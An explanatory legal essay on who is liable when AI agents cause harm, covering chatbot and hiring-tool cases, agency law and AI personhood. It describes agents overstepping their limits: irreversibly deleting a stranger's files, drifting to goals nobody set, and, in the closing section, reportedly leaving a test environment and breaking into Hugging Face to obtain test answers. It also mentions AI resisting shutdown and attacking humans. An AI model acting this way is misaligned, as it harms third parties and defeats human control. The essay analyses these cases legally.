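Deleted data falls somewhere between a broken object and lost money. American courts have disagreed about whether losing it counts as property damage, mostly in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that a company that lost the programming of its computers had suffered physical damage. Three years later, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. If the physiotherapist had kept paper files and somebody had burned them, she would clearly have a claim for property damage, and it would be strange if she lost that claim by storing them electronically. But the disks that held her records still work, and the defendants will point that out.

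### Is an AI system a product?

Product liability could let her recover without proving carelessness, but the economic loss rule applies there too. Software has features of both products and services, so she would also have to show that the agent is a product. People who provide services are normally liable only for negligence.

The leading American ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a character on the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's founders and Google. The company argued that the app was a service, that product liability does not cover intangible content, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

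In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, allowed the case to continue. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. An earlier court had dismissed a claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat* for that reason. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product, because that claim concerned a defect in the app itself. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it.

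That line is easier to apply to an agent than to a chatbot. Deleting a folder does not express an idea, so a claim about the deletion concerns how the software works. It may be harder to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, because companies supply agents in different ways. An app that anyone can download looks like a product, while an agent that a consultant has adapted to one company's accounts looks more like a service.

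Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. According to Rinkerman, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power. If a small firm built the freight company's tidying tool on a large developer's model, the physiotherapist could try the same claim against the developer. A developer that only sold access to a model that wasn't defective would have a good defense.

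Conway was deciding only whether the case could go on, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. In a related Texas case, the parties expected a settlement to also resolve similar suits, Mealey's reported. In October Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, and Disney was preparing a $20 million bid for its assets, according to *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia then objected to the bidding process and asked the court not to let the process excuse the two companies' conduct before the bankruptcy,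 Mealey's reported.

No other court has to follow the ruling, which a Politico journalist called AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The case ended without a trial or an appeal.

### What is wrong with the model?

Even if an agent is a product, the victim has to identify a defect, and American law recognises three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. A design defect affects every unit. A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a risk.

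Warnings suit cases like that of Garcia, who said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Nobody could have warned the physiotherapist, because nobody knew she was at risk. A warning to the freight company might have helped her, but only if the office manager read it and changed the settings.

Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, though he concedes that the old categories do not fit AI neatly. This would help victims a great deal, because a manufacturer is liable for such defects however careful it was. A court can compare a cracked bottle with a sound one, but every copy of a model is the same, so somebody has to decide how good the training data should have been. That is very close to asking whether the developer was careless. The proposal would work best against a developer that had broken its own written standards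 for data.

That leaves design defects, for which courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states the victim must show a "reasonable alternative design" that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. The risk-utility test is essentially the Hand formula applied to a product instead of to conduct. California allows either test but limits the consumer-expectation test to products that ordinary people know well enough to have expectations about. Under the risk-utility test, it makes the manufacturer justify its design once the victim shows that the design caused the injury.

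Most people would expect a tidying tool to leave strangers' files alone. Their expectations of software that works unsupervised for hours are less clear, and a judge might well insist on the risk-utility test. That would raise the question of what counts as a reasonable alternative design for a trained model.

One answer is that the agent should have been trained differently. The physiotherapist's expert would need to say which examples or instructions would have prevented the deletion without making the agent worse at other work. Proving it could require a new training run, which for a large model costs many millions of dollars, more than almost any individual could afford.

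She could also point to another company's model. Suppose the agent's model deletes somebody else's files in 10 of every 100,000 tidying jobs, and the rival model does so in 2. The rival model would avoid eight in ten of these accidents, so it would probably have avoided hers. This argument is cheaper to prove if somebody has already tested both models on the same jobs. The developer will reply that the rival model is slower or refuses too many legitimate requests.

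The easiest alternative to prove is different software around the same model, such as narrower permissions, a bin for recovering deleted files, or a confirmation step before anything irreversible. Yao notes that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have approval steps for some risky operations. A company would struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical when its competitors' products include it. It can still argue that customers buy agents to avoid approving every step, and Yao admits that people may get used to confirmation requests and click through them.

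Litigation over agents will therefore probably focus much more on permissions and confirmations than on what happened in training. That would help the physiotherapist more than the victim of an agent that got around its controls, because better controls of the same sort might have failed too.

### What has reached the courts

California's courts may be the first to examine these design questions in detail. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT from several counties into one coordinated proceeding. Most involve people who died or who say they suffered psychological harm after long use of the chatbot. OpenAI supported the coordination, and two plaintiffs opposed it. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective and paused the cases until a coordination judge took over.

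The petition for coordination, which initially covered eight cases, lists the features that the plaintiffs consider design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations, and sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot flatters users and affirms what they feel. OpenAI could switch off the memory without changing the model, so an alternative design is easy to describe. An alternative would be harder to describe for sycophancy, which comes largely from training. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged a "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot harms.

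In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and two colleagues (2026) examined federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026. They searched a government database, found 727 opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. They developed categories by reading sample cases, had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify the rest, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. Agreement on the topic of the case was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

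| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The largest group is mostly cases in which someone used AI to write court documents. Excluding that group leaves 342 opinions, of which only 38, about 11%, concern the harmful conduct that tort law is meant to deal with. Some of the 38 have little to do with dangerous AI, such as one in which a company complained that another had used its AI service without paying. Others are closer to the physiotherapist's problem. In one, plaintiffs accused a railway of relying on automated track monitoring instead of physical protection such as fences. Another suit alleged that Uber's software had flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault, and that Uber neither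 warned the passenger nor changed the driver.

Yu and Hutson found that courts relied mainly on existing law. They also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. About 26% of the recorded incidents (261) involved safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. They conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognises. Many claims also end before a judge considers the harm, for example because the plaintiff agreed to private arbitration or the defendant has immunity under Section 230. The physiotherapist never accepted any terms of service, so arbitration would not be an obstacle in that case.

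The small number of tort cases in the study is weak evidence about tort law. Accident claims mostly go to state courts, which the researchers did not search, so none of the twelve ChatGPT cases could appear in their data. Lawsuits that settle early produce no opinion. The researchers also suggest that newer systems may not have been in use long enough to produce many federal rulings. The figures still support their finding that American judges have so far stayed on the first step of the ladder.

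### Refine the law or change who pays?

Herbosch thinks judges should keep to existing doctrine, with some adjustments. He argues that AI agents resemble traditional products in most respects that matter, and that special problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems that greatly benefit outsiders. Full liability can discourage the use of the second kind. A hospital that must pay for every mistake a diagnostic agent makes, but cannot charge for all the good the agent does, may stop using it.

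Catherine Sharkey of New York University similarly argued in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability can handle systems that keep changing after release, and that lawsuits produce information regulators can use. Douglas reports that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, is drafting principles on civil liability for AI that would fit the existing legal system. The Institute's principles are not binding, but its endorsement in the 1960s helped persuade most states to adopt strict liability for defective products, so judges may well follow it on AI too.

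The opposing view is that agents break the link between human fault and harm. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* states that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful outcome. That is wrong about negligence, which exists largely to deal with harm that nobody intended. The argument is stronger when everybody was careful. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses caused by advanced machines.

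Lior's position shows that the two camps are closer than they seem. She considers tort law "very flexible and adaptable" and does not want to replace it, but for now she would hold companies strictly liable for their AI, as the law does with the owner of a tiger. Once AI has its equivalent of seat belts and airbags, she expects negligence to take over. Herbosch and Lior both want courts to use tort law, so the main open question is who bears the $500,000 of yearly harm that remains in the earlier example after the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution.

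Lawyers in England and Singapore who have examined the same question mostly favour existing law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It found that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The drafters considered only harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Pinsent Masons' summary, they expect that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. This makes sense, because a user who controls less has fewer chances to be careless.

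Courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, so this one will probably carry weight. But the Taskforce is not a neutral source, and it was unlikely to conclude that English law does not work. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, describes it as an industry-led body whose task is to promote the use of English law for technology.

The Singaporean paper is more doubtful. Its working group of more than twenty lawyers, officials and academics met between March and May 2026. Most of them thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases with some adaptation, but they expected claimants, especially consumers, to face serious practical difficulties. Contracts can divide risks among developers and deployers, but third parties generally cannot enforce them. The group considered strict liability, which would spare victims the dispute over which company was at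 fault, but worried that liability might have no clear limit and that people might take less care if somebody else always paid. IMDA left open who should pay when every company took proper safeguards and the agent still did something unforeseeable.

### Looking for the point of departure

Yao offers the most detailed attempt to make existing law fit agents. Instead of asking what the model "intended", a court would read the log and ask where the agent departed from what a human had authorised. The answer determines which old rule applies:

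- **Pure tool use.** A person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- **An agent following instructions.** The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.
- **A person following an agent's advice.** A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases is an example. The lawyer should have checked, but the developer shares the blame if the software presented its inventions as real sources.
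- **Autonomous drift.** The agent takes up a goal that no one gave it. The user is not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Developers would also have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Their agents would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how reliable their information is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold missing or incomplete logs against a company. An advantage of this standard is that judges could check for these features without understanding the model.

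In the physiotherapist's case, the log would show a human goal (tidy the accounts) and a sensible chain of steps from that goal to the deletion, so the agent was following instructions and had not drifted. But it did something irreversible to a third party without asking, so Yao would look to the "developer or deployer" that gave it such freedom. However, the freight company is both the deployer and the user, so the rule that protects it as a client could also make it liable for how it set up the agent.

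The comparison with contractors is also incomplete. A client can escape liability for a human contractor's methods partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao has to add a new rule that makes whoever built or deployed it liable.

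## Can an AI system be an agent or a person in law?

The common law already has a rule for human agents like the one Yao had to add for AI. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if it was not at fault in hiring, training or supervising the employee. If judges treated the freight company's program as they would its office manager, the physiotherapist could skip most of the argument over permissions and alternative designs.

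### Consent, control and frolics

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential but non-binding summary of American case law, defines agency as requiring both to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

Profiting from someone's work does not make you their principal. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a woman sued over an email posted on a website that accused her of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. The defendants included a commercial sponsor that had given the site's operator $8,000. As Deborah DeMott recounts in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, all the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because it had no right to control what he published.

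An agent can commit the principal to a contract if the agent has actual or apparent authority. Agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal did.

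DeMott describes one case in which a company was not bound by someone who appeared to act for it, and one in which it was. In the first, a man bought scrap railway cars for about $116,000 with a cheque that bounced, and the seller sued a company that had given the buyer an email address under its domain name. The seller lost because, the court reasoned, if an email address were enough to bind the company, a night watchman could make the same contracts as its president. In the second, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had to honour the ordinary fees its agent had promised some singers, although it had secretly told him to offer less generous terms. The singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

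Agents owe their principals loyalty. Unless the principal consents, they may not take payments from the other party to a deal, compete with the principal or use confidential information for their own purposes.

For accident victims, the most important rule is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The rule generally leaves out independent contractors, because the client does not control how they work. An English judge set another limit in 1834, when he said that a master was not liable for a servant "going on a frolic of his own". An employer is probably still liable if a delivery driver knocks someone down while taking a slightly longer route to buy lunch, but not if the driver has borrowed the van for a weekend at the seaside.

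### No wrongdoer, no wrong

DeMott, the chief drafter of the Restatement, leaves little room in it for AI agents. Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and in law "person" includes companies and governments but not software. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion on the basis of consent, because agency requires both sides to agree and current AI agents cannot genuinely do so.

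Treating an AI system as an instrument is sometimes worse for the user. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, so the user cannot escape responsibility by showing that it did something nobody anticipated. In contract law, Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while he slept, might have had a defence under American law if a human assistant had made the agreement. He had asked for a speaking slot or some meetings, so the assistant arguably lacked actual authority, and access to his email might not have created apparent authority. But if the AI agent is only an instrument, its message counts as his own, as if he had faxed it.

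In tort, an AI system's lack of legal personality hurts the victim more than the user. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so it applies only if the employee committed one. A program owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot breach one. A freight company that uses an AI agent is therefore liable only for its own carelessness, even if the agent did something that would have been plainly careless in a person.

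Gabison and Xian note that principals must also take reasonable care in choosing and supervising their agents. They expect victims to rely on negligent supervision if an AI agent hands part of a job to other AI agents. These claims suit software reasonably well, but the physiotherapist would again have to prove what the company did wrong, which vicarious liability would have spared her.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a harder case. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue any of the programs, and the user can say that the request was lawful and that supervising every step was impossible. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "structural void". The term overstates the problem for ordinary accidents, where the user may have been careless in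 deploying the agent, but it is more accurate for areas of law that depend on what somebody knew or intended. They propose using features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals would be evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would be evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards would be evidence of their care.

### Contracts that no human read

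Legislators dealt with contracts first. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The act is a clear example of a gap-filling statute. The drafters used the term "electronic agent" but regarded the program as its user's tool. In their official comments, they anticipated programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

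Section 14 does not settle what happens when a program agrees to something its user would never have accepted. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. But the other side may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. The rule would probably not have helped Heyneman, because an event organiser who hears that somebody wants a sponsorship at a normal price has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had offered 24 million francs, the organiser would have had to ask whether the offer was a mistake.

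The leading case on what a program's user "knew" is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's software then offered ether at its fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing other customers' positions, accepted that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

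Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, a defence that required B2C2 to have known about the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened. The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who had set the fallback price, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected to exploit anyone's error, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

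The majority's approach depended on the software being deterministic, so that the programmer had in effect made the decision in advance. That reasoning fits AI agents poorly. A developer who trains a general model has no view about any particular bargain, and a deployer who tells it to "get a good price" may not have one either. A court that looked for the programmer's knowledge might find none, and a company could then keep a windfall that an honest human trader would have had to return. Mance's test and the Model Law avoid this result because they depend on what somebody ought to have realised.

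### An airline's chatbot and a hiring tool

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to use its chatbot's independence as a defence. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him to buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

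Air Canada's argument was weak even under agency law, because a company is often liable for what its human staff tell customers. (California has since passed a statute barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously.) Rivers found that the airline itself had made a negligent misrepresentation, so he did not need to decide what a chatbot is. Negligent misrepresentation is a tort that can compensate purely financial loss when somebody reasonably relies on what the defendant told them. The case would not help the physiotherapist much, because she did not rely on anything the freight company said and because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts.

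In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the word "agent" has its old legal meaning. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. US discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was an agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling is consistent with DeMott's position that software cannot be an agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company and therefore a person in law. The ruling matters in practice because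 a company that takes over somebody else's legally regulated task may also take on the legal duties, even if software does the work.

In 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that the central question is whether the system has a "disparate impact" on applicants over 40, meaning that it puts them at a disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it to. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to find a human with a discriminatory motive. Workday later argued that the federal age statute gives job applicants no such claim. HR Dive reported that the recent Supreme Court decision Workday relied on did not persuade Lin.

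On 22 June 2026 the court granted part of another motion to dismiss but let claims under California's discrimination law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that it was enough for now that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Workday therefore faces nationwide claims under California law, according to Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

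### Should AI agents count as employees?

In a 2020 article, Anat Lior argued that courts should apply by analogy the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. The AI would count as the agent and the human or company behind it as the principal, who would be strictly liable. The AI would not have to be a legal person, because nobody would seek damages from it. The usual reasons for vicarious liability carry over well, since a company that uses agents does more business than it otherwise could, keeps the profits, and can insure against accidents.

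A court that adopted Lior's employee analogy would do well to leave out the frolic rule. Under that rule, as stated in the Restatement, an employee is outside the scope of employment when pursuing an independent course that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI agent that takes up a goal nobody gave it closely fits this description. If courts applied the rule to AI, victims would lose their claim in the cases that worry people most. DeMott's comparison to a fax machine is better for victims in those cases.

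The other repair is a standard for deciding when an AI agent has done something wrong. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes one. Ayres and Balkin say that the law already judges people without knowing what they were thinking. It sometimes presumes that they intended the likely consequences of their acts, and it sometimes compares their conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would apply a similar approach to AI. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, they would hold the people who design and use an AI system liable for failing to take reasonable care. They argue that the more lenient standards for humans exist to protect human freedom, and that today's programs have no freedom to protect.

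They also write that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". This attractive principle can mean two things. Suppose a company's agent does a million tidying jobs a year and makes a wrong deletion in one of every 50,000, causing $30,000 of harm each time. That is 20 deletions and $600,000 of harm a year. If a court compares each deletion with what a careful clerk would have done, the company probably pays the whole $600,000. If the court asks whether the company was careful in choosing and configuring the agent, it may pay nothing.

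Ayres and Balkin do not consistently adopt either reading. Their statement about substitution suggests the first. But they compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, which suggests the second. Only the first reading gives the physiotherapist the same claim she would have had against a human clerk's employer.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. The Regulatory Review reports that they would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. This would supply the missing wrong more directly. If a program could breach a duty, courts could hold its principal liable in the ordinary way, though someone would still have to specify which duties apply.

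### Incentives that do not work on software

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is more doubtful about what agency law can do. He uses it to identify problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has to interpret a vague instruction, but does not propose applying it directly to AI. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which site, products or sales methods the user would accept.

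People manage human agents with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt thinks that all three work poorly on AI agents:

- **Incentives.** A bonus motivates somebody who wants money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training has made it pursue, and it often fails because it cannot do the job, which a bonus will not fix. Training it to care about its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that loyalty rules exist to prevent.
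- **Monitoring.** Agents can act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Humans are also badly placed to check systems that somebody bought because they outperform humans. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in similar ways.
- **Enforcement.** Fines and prison mean little to a program. Switching it off may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable system might resist.

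These are good reasons to doubt that a lawsuit would deter an AI agent, but weaker reasons to reject vicarious liability, which is aimed at the employer. A company that has to pay for wrong deletions will want a better agent, narrower permissions or a smaller role for AI, whether or not the threat of damages affects the software itself.

Kolt's more troubling point for Lior's proposal is that a company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI less, because a principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has. Under the employee–contractor distinction, the freight company could say that its agent resembles a contractor because the company set the goal and left the method to the agent. A sensible version of the analogy would therefore base liability on how much control the company could have had, not how much it chose to exercise.

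In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Deven Desai, who teaches business law at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Mark Riedl, who teaches computer science there, think that much of this discussion starts in the wrong place. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and then look for engineering that avoids them, much of which already exists. For example, an AI agent that books a flight usually does so through an API, a fixed set of requests that the airline's computers accept from other software. The airline can refuse any request that lacks a valid payment, however strange the agent's plan is. Desai and Riedl say such limits are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents, because they block the act instead of punishing it later. They would also use training to discourage harmful acts and have agents explain their plans before acting, so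 that users can step in.

Agency law is useful mainly for problems that engineers have neglected. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent.

But the physiotherapist needs a legal doctrine because a technical limit, the permission setting, was wrong. Engineering can reduce the number of accidents, but liability rules determine who pays for those that remain. They also influence how much companies spend on engineering, since technical limits cost money and companies need a reason to pay for them.

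### Whose agent is it?

Every analogy with employment depends on identifying the employer. The deployer seems the natural choice because it sets the goal, supplies the password and can stop the work. But the developer decides, through training and hidden instructions, how the agent will interpret any goal. In an example from The Regulatory Review, a developer uses an instruction the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals". She argues that agency law has no category for them and that lawmakers should reshape duties such as loyalty to cover them.

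*Batzel* suggests that the developer's profits would not make it a principal. The developer's continuing influence over how the agent behaves might make it one, since the sponsor in that case lacked control. The Restatement also allows an agent to have two principals at once.

Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. In the physiotherapist's case, the freight company could have confined the agent to its own folders, and the developer could have trained it to ask before deleting anything. The developer is probably richer, but ability to pay is a dubious criterion by itself because it would make the largest company in the chain pay for everyone else's mistakes.

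For contracts, the deployer or user should be the principal, as under the Model Law, because the other party thinks it is dealing with that person and usually does not know who trained the model. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill on agents for consumers, treats authority similarly. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require agents to have documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope from the user and to keep records of their actions.

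Accidents are different because the victim did not choose to deal with the developer or the company using its system. The simplest rule would let her claim from either and let the two share the cost by contract. Gabison and Xian explain that this sharing needs a legal rule first, because developers and users can bargain over a risk only once they know which of them would otherwise bear it. The developer's best objection, which they also give, is that it cannot foresee everything customers will do with its product and so cannot price the risk.

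### Electronic persons

A more radical solution would make the AI system itself the defendant. A legal person does not need a human body or mind. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, usually to organise rights and debts among humans, from natural persons, who exist independently of the law and are recognised by it. Proposals to make AI pay for accidents mostly involve fictional personhood, while arguments that an AI might deserve rights for its own sake involve natural personhood. Conflating the two makes the subject needlessly confusing.

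In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Experts in AI, robotics and law objected in an open letter in April 2018. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo 2018) sets out their legal argument, which rejected three possible models for the new status: the natural person, the company and the trust. Robots with the status of natural persons could claim human rights. Humans direct companies and trusts, whereas the robot was supposed to act on its own. The signatories also thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. A Commission document published later that month did not mention electronic persons, and the EU has not created any.

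Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, thinks both sides confused being a person with being able to act in business. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they traded on a large scale. A master could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to manage. Mukherjee and Chang explain that creditors could claim the full debt from the master if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave had acted independently in managing it. The example shows that a legal system can set money aside for an agent's debts without making the agent a person, though Pagallo does not recommend copying the Romans.

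President Javier Milei of Argentina revived the idea of AI persons in 2026 by proposing to let AI agents own and run companies and bear responsibility for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that something with no money to lose and no body to imprison cannot be held to account. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made a historical version of this objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced, and an AI person might have no such officeholders.

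Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend AI rights for a different reason. Their argument concerns future systems that have their own goals and can pursue them against human wishes. If humans can switch such a system off or take whatever it earns, it has little to lose by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give it a few private-law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs) but not the vote.

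Suppose an attack would gain the AI 50 units once, and trade with humans would gain it 10 units a year. If the AI expects trade to last more than five years and has no preference for early gains, trade is worth more to it than an attack. But if humans can confiscate the 10 units whenever they like, trade is worth almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on the AI valuing future gains and on humans keeping their word. It fails if an attack would gain the AI more than any realistic amount of trade could. It also has little bearing on present-day accidents, since nothing suggests that the freight company's tidying agent was weighing an attack against trade.

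Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho provided in 2022 that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah passed a similar law in 2024, as Mukherjee and Chang note. These bans prevent a company from blaming an electronic person, but they do not establish who must pay instead. They also may not prevent every workaround. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that under some existing statutes a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company.

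### A defendant with no money

The most common objection to electronic persons is that they would protect their makers. In the earlier negligence example, a developer that had to pay for a $50 million harm would spend $1 million a year on monitoring to cut the risk from 4% to 1%. Now suppose that the AI system is a separate person with $2 million in assets, which the developer provided, and that victims can sue nobody else. Monitoring then saves the developer only

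(0.04 − 0.01) × $2,000,000 = $60,000

a year. It will not spend $1 million to save $60,000, and a victim who lost $50 million will recover at most $2 million. For monitoring to be worth its price, the electronic person would need about $33 million ($1 million divided by 0.03).

The objection is sound, but it assumes that victims could sue nobody else. Human employees are persons, yet the people they harm can still sue the employer. A legislature could create electronic persons and leave every existing claim against developers and deployers in place. Companies can also limit their losses without electronic persons. A developer can already put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay.

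If the existing claims stay, however, it is hard to see what the new legal person adds. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attributing an AI system's conduct to the people behind it serves the practical purposes that personhood is supposed to serve. The only real addition would be a fund for victims when nobody was careless, and a legislature can require insurance without creating a person to hold it. If the developer had to carry $50 million of cover, an insurer that could check for monitoring would charge at least $2 million a year if the developer did not monitor the system and $500,000 if it did. The developer would then monitor the system, and the victim would be paid.

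## Who answers for the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Hugging Face had a better defendant to sue than the physiotherapist did. One wealthy company had both built and deployed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it could not blame a separate developer or deployer.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state of California later alleged that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

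### Hacking laws without a human hacker

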